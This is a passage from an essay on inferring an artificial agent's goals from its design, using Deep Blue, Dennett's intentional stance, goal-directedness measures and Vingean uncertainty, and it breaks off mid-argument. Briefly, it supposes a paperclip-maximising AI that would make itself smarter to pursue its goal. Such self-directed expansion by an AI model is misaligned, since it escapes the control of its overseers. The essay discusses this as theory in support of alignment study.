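# Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its design without predicting its individual actions

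## What the makers of a chess program know before it plays

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, becoming the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a match at tournament speed. Its designers could have predicted, confidently and correctly, that it would play to win, even though they could not have predicted which moves it would make.

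People who build a program that chooses better than they do cannot foresee its actions, but they have good grounds for saying what the actions are for. Those grounds are *design evidence*, which is what someone knows about a system from its code, architecture, objective and training. *Behavioural evidence* comes from watching what the system does. Chess is a convenient example of how much can be inferred from design evidence, because the rules define winning and Deep Blue's builders later published a good deal about how it worked.

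### How Deep Blue chose a move

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position with its own legal replies, and so on. This branching structure is the *game tree*. *Search* means computing the consequences of possible actions and comparing them before acting, which in chess means exploring the tree. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the chips' designer, traces the basic method to a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. A computer that could follow every line to the end of the game would need only the scores +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Chess has far too many lines for that, so the search stops at some depth, and an *evaluation function* gives each position it has reached a numerical score, usually in pawns or hundredths of a pawn.

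The program then passes the scores back up the tree using a rule called minimax. A position where the program is to move gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and a position where the opponent is to move gets the lowest, because a competent opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. For example, say the program has two possible moves and looks one reply ahead. After move A the opponent can choose between positions worth +3 and −1, and after move B between positions worth +1 and 0. This makes move A worth −1 and move B worth 0, so the program plays B, even though +3 was the highest score in the tree. The programmers supply this way of comparing futures rather than a list of good moves, and the program uses it to calculate its move.

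Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three members of the IBM team, attributed Deep Blue's success to several factors, including a search engine on a single chip, massive parallelism, a strong emphasis on extending the search and a complex evaluation function. According to Hsu's article, the 1997 machine had 480 such chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole system sustained about 200 million a second, or close to 40 billion for each move. Its ordinary search went about 12 plies deep, a ply being one move by one player. In a search of that depth, a single workstation handled the first four plies, all 30 workstations shared the next four, and the chips handled the last four. The number of positions grew about a thousandfold at each of the first two stages. The software searched "forcing" lines to about 40 plies. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning made such depths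 possible by letting the search skip the remaining replies to a bad move once it had found one good reply.

Murray Campbell did much of the work on the evaluation function. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he recalled that the 1997 chips could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns on the board, up from a few thousand the year before. The team had to decide in which contexts each pattern mattered and how much. They started with guesses and slowly corrected them. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin came in daily to play against the machine and sent notes about any move that looked suspicious, including moves it had only considered. Campbell spent most of his time working out whether the fault lay in the search, the evaluation or Benjamin's judgement.

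### Programs that learn their own evaluation

People chose all of Deep Blue's patterns, but most later systems work differently. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell credited machine learning with most of the progress since 1997, and neural networks in particular with most of it in the last ten to fifteen years.

A *neural network* is a long series of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, called its weights. It takes in a board position as numbers and outputs other numbers. Training consists of measuring how far the output is from what the trainers wanted, changing the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a great many times. Two kinds of network matter most for board games. A *policy network* maps a position to probabilities over the possible moves. A *value network* maps a position to an estimate of the final result, so it is an evaluation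 function produced by training rather than written by a programmer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined both kinds with search.

Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*. Alan Turing (1950) described the principle, which is to build the machine so that whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal becomes less likely to recur, and whatever led up to a reward signal becomes more likely to. He added that these definitions do not assume the machine has feelings. In a board game, the reward is usually the result. The program plays a huge number of games, often against itself, and training gradually adjusts the weights to make the choices that came before wins more likely.

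Deep Blue is much easier to reason about from its design than a trained program is. The makers of a trained program choose its architecture, objective and training procedure, but they do not write its weights, and they cannot look up what a given weight is for as Campbell could look up the value of a pattern.

### Vinge's Principle

Even in the easier case, the team could not predict the machine's moves. Most of them were weak chess players compared with the machine. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, a 1996 Scientific American interview, the programmer Joseph Hoane said that any cheap commercial program could thrash him. Hsu wrote that he only needed to know whether a feature of a position was important, not to play well himself. Campbell, the strongest player among them, was a former champion of Alberta, but computers had overtaken him in the early 1980s. He told the Computer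 History Museum that the machine would often play a move that upset the team. They would assume there was a bug, investigate at length, and find that "it had to play that move, there was no choice," because any alternative would have lost or badly damaged its position. This happened more often as the programs grew stronger.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Nobody on the team that built it could play that well, so none of them could have made those predictions. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) concludes that in creating a superhuman player, the programmers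 "necessarily sacrificed" their ability to foresee its specific play.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) observed that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the program. An opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to work out the most rational one and expect the machine to play it. Dennett noted that this could fail, for example, because the opponent might be worse than the computer at finding that move.

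The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who planned but never wrote a sequel about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces his account of once trying a similar story. The science-fiction editor John Campbell sent a rejection that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory, later turned the remark into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, since an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart already. Vinge himself drew the gloomier conclusion that the world will pass beyond human understanding once such intelligences exist. The principle named after him is much narrower, ruling out exact prediction of an agent's actions but leaving open what else one might know about it.

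The argument shows only that the weaker player must fail to predict some of the stronger player's moves, not how many, and plenty of moves in any chess game are obvious to both. Being hard to predict also doesn't prove skill. A machine that moved at random would be unpredictable, but anyone would expect it to lose. Part of Deep Blue's unpredictability had nothing to do with how well it played. Hsu told Scientific American that the parallel search introduced some randomness, so the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position.

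The restriction to complicated domains also matters. An adult who knows the best replies at noughts and crosses cannot lose to a superintelligence. Chess also has positions that are simple in this sense. Deep Blue had databases giving the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and a person with the same databases could look up the same results. Arbital's version also assumes that the predictor has no machine aid. By 2005, according to Campbell, modern computers given enough time reproduced practically every move Deep Blue had made. So whether a move can be predicted depends on the predictor and the resources available, and better tools may make an unpredictable move predictable.

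### Running the program by hand

In a comment on the entry, a reader of Arbital objected that Deep Blue's moves were predictable because it only followed instructions. The reader argued that someone with a copy of the program could carry out the same instructions on paper and arrive at the same move, only more slowly.

Calculating Deep Blue's move by hand is hopeless in practice. At one position a second, 40 billion positions would take more than 1,200 years, and Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each of them. A person who had the time would be running Deep Blue by hand. They would learn the move only at the end of the calculation, as the spectators did, and could not have found it sooner from their own understanding of chess. They could even beat Kasparov this way if he were willing to wait, as the argument for the principle implies for anyone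 who has the predictions.

The objection is persuasive partly because it seems that anyone who knows the program already knows what it will do. Turing described this as a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The Deep Blue team knew the rules of chess, the search procedure and the value of every pattern. The best move in a given position followed from these, but 480 chips still took some minutes to find it.

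The reader had a point about the word "better". If a slow calculation counts as a person's own ability, the gap between that person and Deep Blue is one of speed. Novelists use the same gap. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Vinge's Principle concerns what people can foresee by their own thinking in the time they have, which is the foresight that matters to someone who must decide whether to switch a machine on.

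### Action, aim and success

Before a chess program plays, its makers might want to know its next *action*, its *aim* (what it is trying to bring about), or its *success* (whether it will bring that about). Vinge's Principle rules out knowing the action in advance, but not the aim or the success.

The people who built Deep Blue knew its aim. It chose its moves by comparing the positions they led to, and it scored those positions by how well it stood in the game. From this the team could predict its conduct in some detail without predicting individual moves. Campbell explained, for example, why the team agreed before the match that people would handle draw offers. As long as its score showed an advantage, the machine would have turned down every offer, even in an endgame that grandmasters know cannot be won, and kept Kasparov at the board for perhaps two more hours until the fifty-move rule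 ended the game. The example also shows that a favourable score does not always mean a winnable game. Hsu wrote that chess computers "optimize precisely what their programmers tell them to optimize," and that this sometimes produced strange behaviour, which the team had to correct by adding more chess knowledge.

Success was much less certain. In February 1996 an earlier version of the machine had lost to Kasparov by four points to two. Campbell had gone into that match believing the computer was about as good as the champion, but he told Scientific American that nobody could see how such different strengths and weaknesses would interact. Expectations for the computer were lower before the rematch. DeCoste, in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, doubted that Deep Blue's brute-force search would be enough to win, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the second match, records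 that most experts expected Kasparov to take at least four of the six points. They were wrong, but their expectation was not unreasonable. The result was hardly in doubt against the commercial programs of the day, which were so easy to beat that the team stopped using them for practice.

Deep Blue had the same goal in both matches against Kasparov, but it lost one and won the other. Predicting whether a program will succeed therefore requires some knowledge of its strength and the obstacles it faces, as well as its goal. According to Arbital's entry, as people grow more confident in a chess program's power, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. This raises the question of how people can know a program's goal, and how likely it is to achieve it, without knowing the moves that will decide the game.

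## What it means for a program to pursue a goal

Saying that Deep Blue was trying to win can mean that it chose its moves by working out which ones led to good positions. It can also mean, more loosely, that its moves were the sort one would expect from something that wanted to win. Both claims were true of Deep Blue, but only the looser one holds for many other systems, which limits what anyone can infer about their behaviour in new situations.

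### Choosing by predicted consequences

A system is *consequentialist*, in the sense used here, if it selects actions because of their predicted consequences. The word carries no moral meaning. Yudkowsky's account of the idea, Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, uses the example of an imaginary machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Anyone who infers that this machine would make itself smarter, given the chance, is assuming that it can do four things:

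1. forecast what will happen if it improves itself and what will happen if it doesn't;
2. forecast that the results differ in the relevant respect, with self-improvement leading to more paperclips;
3. rank results by how many paperclips they contain;
4. output the action that it forecasts will lead to the most paperclips.

Deep Blue could do all of this within a game of chess. Its search forecast the positions each move could lead to, the forecasts differed in score, minimax ranked the moves by those scores, and the machine played the top-ranked one. A program can fail at one step and still manage the others. Suppose a sacrifice wins only after 20 quiet plies, but the program's search stops after 12. The program correctly ranks wins above losses, but its forecast shows only a lost piece, so it rejects the move.

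An order of preference is often not enough to choose an action, because forecasts are usually uncertain. A player who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss cannot tell from this order alone whether to accept a certain draw or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. If a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the gamble is worth 0.2 on average, so the player should take it. A *utility function* assigns such numbers to outcomes. Minimax needs only the order of preference, because it treats the opponent's reply as certain.

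Deep Blue forecast only what would happen on the chessboard. People can follow consequences from one domain into another. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car to fetch milk from the supermarket. Deep Blue's goals were also limited to the board. It aimed for good chess positions and did not consider prize money when choosing moves.

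### Habits shaped by past results

Other systems act as if they foresaw results, but they don't predict anything. Arbital calls them *pseudoconsequentialist*, and its main example is natural selection. We can fairly say that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, although nobody predicted that they would. Spiders whose genes led them to build good webs left more offspring, and after millions of years the web looks planned.

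A rat that has learned a maze may be repeating a series of turns that led to food last time. A reinforcement-learning program that plays the video game Pong may be repeating moves that won before, with no model of what will happen if it moves the paddle up. In both cases, past results explain the behaviour, which will keep producing those results as long as the environment stays much the same.

The difference shows when the environment changes. If someone moves a wall in the maze, a rat that has learned only the turns will walk into it, while a rat that can work out where each turn leads may find another way round. Human genes spread because they led people to do things that produced children, but birth control lets people do those things without having children. A designer with foresight would have anticipated this and changed the design, whereas natural selection can only favour whichever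 genes have actually left more descendants.

Experiments with Pong show how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a program is pursuing a goal or following a fixed routine. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a network that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. At first, the researchers thought it had learned to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. They then made saliency maps, which show the parts of the image that most affect a network's output. While the network was lining up the shot, its output depended mostly on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the opponent's and the ball's movements, which always followed the same predictable pattern.

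*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that thoroughly outplayed its opponent but could no longer return the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent, even though the ball was still visible. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggests a likely reason. If the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, a network in training can use the paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

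These failures are consistent with a habit, but they don't prove it. A program that forecast the ball's path but inferred the ball's position from the opponent's paddle would fail in the same way. Even Deep Blue would have gone wrong if someone had changed the rules of chess without updating the part of the program that generated legal moves. A program can also plan without a hand-written search, since researchers have found networks that learned to do so. Finding out whether a system was forecasting requires examining its internal workings, because changing the environment only shows what its success depended on.

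Dennett used a similar test in 1971 against the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to describe animals' behaviour without mentioning what they believe or want. In Dennett's example, a mouse in one of Skinner's boxes has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the bar were moved an inch further away, a mouse that had learned only a sequence of movements would jab its nose into empty air, but Dennett plainly expected the mouse to take a fifth step. He argued that Skinner's boxes hid this difference because they left the animal hardly more than one movement that would get the food. Likewise, if a program can succeed in training in only one way, its success doesn't show whether it has learned the movement or the aim.

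### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *Intentional Systems*, which contains both the mouse and the unpredictable chess computer, distinguishes three ways of predicting what such a machine will do. The *physical stance* uses the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature. It is hopeless for predicting a chess move, but it is the right way to predict that nothing will happen if the computer isn't plugged in. The *design stance* uses what each part is for and assumes that each works properly. A programmer takes this stance when tracing the program's instructions to find its next move. Dennett recommended the *intentional stance* to the computer's opponent, who assumes that the computer has certain goals and information and expects it to make the most rational move.

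Dennett called anything that people can usefully predict in this last way an *intentional system*. His definition leaves open whether a computer really has beliefs and desires. He thought worrying about this was misplaced, because the predictions are the same whatever we call the states we ascribe to it. A sceptic, he wrote, can "refuse to adopt the Intentional stance toward the computer, and accept its checkmates." The stance works wherever there is reason to think a system is well designed for some end. Dennett counted natural selection as such a reason, so the stance works for spiders as well as for chess programs.

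The intentional stance works for so many kinds of systems that its success reveals little about their mechanisms. Dennett wrote that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the system's design. For example, correctly predicting that a spider will repair its web does not show whether the spider forecasts anything.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Dennett's criterion, arguing that if treating AI systems as agents is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining them, that is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. This may be right if being an agent only means being predictable when treated as one. But it doesn't follow that the system compares predicted results before it acts, and that comparison is what matters when circumstances change.

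Deep Blue's makers knew its design, so they had good reason to take the intentional stance toward it and knew which goal to ascribe. An opponent who had only its moves to go on would have had less basis for both judgments.

### The program that wanted its queen out

The designer of a chess program once told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no rule for bringing the queen out early. Dennett told the story in *Brainstorms* (1978). The philosopher Robert Cummins took it up in *Inexplicit Information* (1986) and worked out several ways such a habit could arise.

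The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scored well enough. If the programmer had the middle game in mind and made the scoring favour aggressive moves, few opening moves would score well enough, and the program would keep turning to the queen too soon. Alternatively, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents would exploit until only the queen could protect its knights. Cummins remarked that in this second case, getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

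Cummins also considered a program that did contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. He argued that even this program would not *believe* that it should. It would carry out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, and could not use the instruction as a premise in its reasoning. Things would be different if a more general rule led the program, while running, to set itself the explicit goal of deploying its queen. Cummins thought this quite likely in practice, but set it aside as the boring case.

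If a chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early comes from its move order or its opponents, early queen development is not one of its goals by Yudkowsky's definition. The program doesn't rank futures by where the queen stands, and it would leave the queen on its starting square if another move passed its tests. The habit isn't pseudoconsequentialist either, because past success in getting the queen out didn't produce it. A trained program might have acquired the same habit because early queen attacks beat weak opponents, but then winning would be the result that shaped the habit.

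By Dennett's standard, the description is legitimate as long as it helps an opponent predict the program's moves. But "it thinks it should" ascribes a mistaken belief about how to win, so winning could still be the program's only goal. Someone who took the remark to mean that the program wanted to bring its queen out for its own sake would expect it to pass up a checkmate to do so, and would probably be wrong.

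### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett did not say how well a goal must predict a system's behaviour before it is reasonable to ascribe that goal to the system. There is still no agreed mathematical definition of a goal, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work towards one. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's decisions by assuming it optimises that function.

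Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It observes where the cheese is and moves towards it or away from it. Suppose that getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. The model of a mouse that wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes moves towards it with probability

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β)

where β is a measure of competence. At β = 0 the model mouse might as well toss a coin, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing correctly. MacDermott and colleagues chose this form because, of all the behaviours that would get the cheese equally often, it is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of competence. They then pick the β that best predicts the real mouse.

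If the real mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, which makes the formula give exactly 0.8. The prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse did. A perfect prediction scores 0, and worse ones score lower. Here the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. Goal-directedness is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

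A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record, good or bad, is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can instead make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

More decisions can provide more evidence, so ten such choices, each with a single best option, could bring the total to 6.9. Multiplying every utility by the same number does not change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a result it cannot influence.

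The score depends heavily on which results the investigator thinks of measuring. If the "result" is the system's own actions, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum, so the score is uninformative. With the target "the queen has left its square by move ten," Dennett's program might well score above zero, since assuming this goal would help to predict its opening moves. The score might drop against opponents who did not provoke the queen, and it would be different again with "the program wins" as the target. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading the measure as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

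The calculation uses only behaviour. A mouse that forecasts where each move leads and a mouse trained to turn towards the cheese out of habit both score 0.69. Nobody can do the calculation for chess, because it requires the expected result of every available move, and weaker players don't know those results for a stronger player's position. The measure gives a precise meaning to the claim that Deep Blue's goal predicts its moves, but Deep Blue's makers had grounds for believing that claim because of how they designed it.

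### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind captures an objective property of a system. In their view, each measure reflects only how well a particular formal model fits the system, and another model might fit it differently.

Part of their case is about *granularity*, or how specifically a goal is described. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse that eats cheese may have wanted that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to the description, and the behaviour so far may fit the longer description as well as the shorter one.

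In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a method that searched for the goal best fitting an agent's behaviour favoured a narrower goal than the one the agent actually had. The researchers computed the best behaviour for an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, and enlarged the region in stages. The agent headed for the region's nearest squares. As the region grew, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because many other ways of behaving would also have reached the region. When the researchers instead used whichever utility function fitted best, the score stayed high, because the agent behaved as if its goal were only the nearest squares.

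Further tests, such as moving the cheese or offering different food, can separate some of these descriptions. But according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent optimises perfectly, and agents built on language models are unlikely to meet them. Examining an agent's design is sometimes more direct. For example, anyone who can read a chess program's evaluation function can check whether it scores a quick win above a slow one, without waiting for a game that offers both.

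Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the model treats the rest of the world as random chance. If two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a serious practical problem, including in chess. But a quantity can have a definite value even if it is impossible to calculate, as with the result of perfect play from the opening position.

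Other researchers have looked for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard object to this on two conceptual grounds. First, different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*, so what an investigator learns from inside one system may not apply to the next. Second, a goal may depend partly on the environment. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese. Cummins had made a similar point with directions to his house. A list of left and right turns leads there even though it doesn't include the location of the house, and the same list leads somewhere else from a different starting point.

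Both objections are good reasons not to examine a network in isolation, but they don't show that goals are subjective. Scales can measure a person's weight even though it depends on which planet the person is on. Design evidence therefore has to include the setting in which a system works. For example, Deep Blue's numbers were about winning at chess only because the team had connected them to a chessboard.

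Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different statistical distributions in each task. They then trained further classifiers (*probes*) to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither linear nor more flexible probes did better than chance when tested on enough networks. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that weights do not directly encode goals, and that most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished in the weights.

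This experiment gives limited support for that conclusion. The networks were linear classifiers, which label points by which side of a boundary they fall on. They did not search, make forecasts or compare the consequences of actions, so each network's "goal" was just the task the researchers had trained it on. The researchers could probably have told many of the networks apart just by giving them points from both tasks and checking which points they classified correctly.

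Other studies had more success with raw weights. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifiers identified which of five sources had produced a network's training data with up to 100% accuracy. With 100 sources, the best accuracy was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks and found that even a small run of consecutive weights revealed a great deal about how they had trained each one. These results show that training can leave a readable trace in the weights. They are not evidence that anyone can read goals there, since such a trace may have nothing to do with the network's goals.

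Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of several interacting agents. Their argument is strongest against someone who observes a system's behaviour, finds a goal that fits, and declares it the only correct description. It is much weaker against the claim that Deep Blue chose its moves by computing and comparing their consequences. That claim is about what the program did between receiving a position and producing a move, and its truth does not depend on who is observing or how finely they describe the goal.

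## Why the result can be predicted when the moves cannot

An amateur who tries to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only look for the best move on the board, and would make the same guess for any other grandmaster in the same position. But calling Kasparov a strong chess player should imply something about what he will do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, therefore asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G," an imaginary grandmaster nowhere near the world title.

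Yudkowsky answers that someone who believes Kasparov is much the better player can predict how the game will end. They think Kasparov will probably win, rather than draw or lose to Mr. G. This prediction is vague, because a huge number of final positions would count as a win for Kasparov, but it can still turn out to be wrong.

Someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through a city they don't know can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but still expects to reach the airport. The passenger knows that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city, and would be just as confident if they had set off from another part of town. Most predictions work differently. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by calculating their movements step by step. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts out showing heads and someone turns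 it over every minute, we can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes without working through each turn. But the same shortcut also gives the right face for every minute in between, whereas the passenger can predict only the destination.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure of an agent's actions but confident of their result. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that as a system becomes more powerful, its specific plans get harder to predict, but some properties of the result get easier to predict. They use this idea to answer the objection that superintelligent systems would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody could say anything about what they would do.

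Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the idea with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose an amateur playing Deep Blue estimates the probability of each legal move before each of the machine's turns. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities, so if the amateur gives a knight move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. In every position, the amateur has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue, because RandomBlue plays no better than the amateur's guesses.

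Suppose a game lasts 40 moves and, in each position, the amateur gives 90% of the probability to sound moves and 10% to moves that would lose to a grandmaster. The amateur can't tell which moves would lose, or would give them no probability. Some must be losing moves, though, because the amateur loses to grandmasters when playing the moves that look best. RandomBlue then has a 10% chance of choosing a losing move on every turn, so its chance of getting through 40 turns without one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If Deep Blue plays a losing move once in 1,000 turns, its chance is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%.

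The amateur can be confident about the result while having almost no chance of predicting every move. Even if they gave a 30% chance to each move that Deep Blue went on to play, which would be quite good guessing, the probability they gave to all 40 moves together would be about one in a billion trillion.

### Why the amateur can believe both things

Strictly speaking, the amateur's beliefs about Deep Blue contradict each other. In principle, someone could calculate a machine's chance of winning by multiplying the probabilities of the moves in each possible game, then adding up the results for the games it wins. This gives the right answer for RandomBlue, which chooses its moves with those probabilities. The amateur assigns the same probabilities to Deep Blue's moves, so the calculation gives the same poor chance of winning, yet the amateur is nearly sure that Deep Blue will win.

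A *logically omniscient* observer, who immediately sees everything that follows from what they know, could not hold both beliefs. They would see which moves lose and stop expecting Deep Blue to play them. If they also had the program, they could work out its move exactly, apart from the slight randomness that Hsu described. The amateur can't do any of this because there are far too many possible games. The amateur's move probabilities are the best they can manage by looking at the board, while their confidence in the result comes from what they know about how the machine chooses moves and how well it plays.

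The trip to the airport differs from chess in that the passenger has no map. The driver's choices depend on streets that the passenger doesn't know, so even a logically omniscient passenger could consistently give each direction one chance in three at every junction and still expect to arrive. In chess, both players can see the whole board, so the amateur's uncertainty about the best move comes entirely from the limits of their own calculation.

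### What a surprising move reveals

Suppose Deep Blue gives up a rook for no obvious reason. Before the move, the amateur thought this sacrifice had a 10% chance of being sound. The amateur expected Deep Blue to play it half the time if it was sound, since there might be another good move, and only 1% of the time if it was unsound. So the amateur's probability for the move was 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, or about 6%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that the sacrifice is sound is now 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%.

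RandomBlue would also play the sacrifice about 6% of the time, but it would do so whether or not the move was sound. Seeing it give up the rook therefore leaves the chance that the sacrifice is sound at 10%. The amateur should now think worse of RandomBlue's position, because most of the moves it might have picked looked better.

Arbital concludes that when Deep Blue makes a very unexpected move, its opponent should usually expect the rest of the game to go worse for them than they had thought. This is less certain than the conclusion about the move itself, because Deep Blue's choice shows only that it scored the move above the alternatives. Either the move was better than it looked or the alternatives were worse. Arbital favours the first explanation because the second would mean that the observer had overrated every other plausible move. But overlooking a single threat can make someone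 overrate all of them. Often, when Campbell's team mistook a surprising move for a bug, the move was the best one available and the machine was in more trouble than the team had realised.

### Instrumental efficiency

An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to an observer if, within some domain, no strategy the observer can think of would serve the agent's preferences better than the agent's own strategy. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* compares this to the stock market. The price of a large company's shares may be badly wrong, but people with only public information cannot reliably say in which direction. Likewise, an efficient chess program may make mistakes, but the observer cannot reliably identify them. Companies themselves are not efficient in this sense. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many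 investors had recognised for years.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, compares a chess program with a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that will lead to a win. Real programs are weaker and would often choose different moves. But he argues that a human master without a computer should assign the same probabilities to the program's next move as to the time machine's. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had imagined a similar device, a circuit of about 100 "single-move-units" that would combine quantum computing with time travel to search all possible games for the best next move (*Chess solver*, 1998).

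The comparison to a time machine is meant as a guide to what an efficient agent will choose, not to how much it can do. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* notes that a time machine could instantly produce the key to a strongly encrypted message, which is more than one should expect even of a superintelligence. The metaphor is meant to keep people from imagining the agent as a mind with habits and weaknesses. For example, people who think about a hypothetical paperclip maximiser often picture themselves persuading it that humans would be useful trading partners. If they pictured a time machine instead, they would ask which future contains more paperclips rather than try to persuade it.

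A chess engine from 1985 might have had visible quirks, like the program in Dennett's story that brought its queen out early. An observer could notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. According to Arbital, an ordinary person can find no such bias in an engine from 2015, and can explain any of its moves only by saying that the move had a good chance of leading to a win.

It is less clear whether this also holds for the best human players. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that even the strongest person could not spot a flaw in a top chess program's play unaided, although he had become more cautious about Go after AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol. Arbital's entry on efficiency makes a weaker claim, that modern chess programs are efficient relative to ordinary people but not relative to grandmasters with hours to think. It adds that an apparent mistake need not be secretly clever.

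The weaker claim fits the evidence better. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, misjudges. White has extra pieces but no way to break through, and Black can hold the draw by moving the king back and forth. Players call this a fortress, and even beginners can see that this one is a draw. Stockfish scores it as a win for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, does no better. The essay also describes a chess puzzle that its writer and a friend decided was a draw after hours of work. Stockfish scored it as a win, but the winning line it gave ended in a fortress.

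Deep Blue's team had expected this kind of mistake when they arranged for people to handle draw offers. Both programs make it because their search stops before it reaches the draw and their score overvalues the extra material. So someone who knows about fortresses can predict some of Stockfish's errors, and Stockfish is not efficient relative to that person in those positions. It would still beat them in practically every game. A reader of the essay suggested that nobody had fixed the problem because Stockfish's developers test every change in games the program plays against itself, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

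### Two engines with different styles

A reader of Arbital raised another difficulty, using two hypothetical superhuman chess programs called UberTal and UberPetrosian. They are named after the world champions Mikhail Tal, who was famous for daring attacks, and Tigran Petrosian, whose defence was almost impenetrable. An expert who could beat neither program could still reliably tell them apart by watching them play each other. The reader asked whether this would contradict the claim that a strong enough program's moves have no explanation except that they win.

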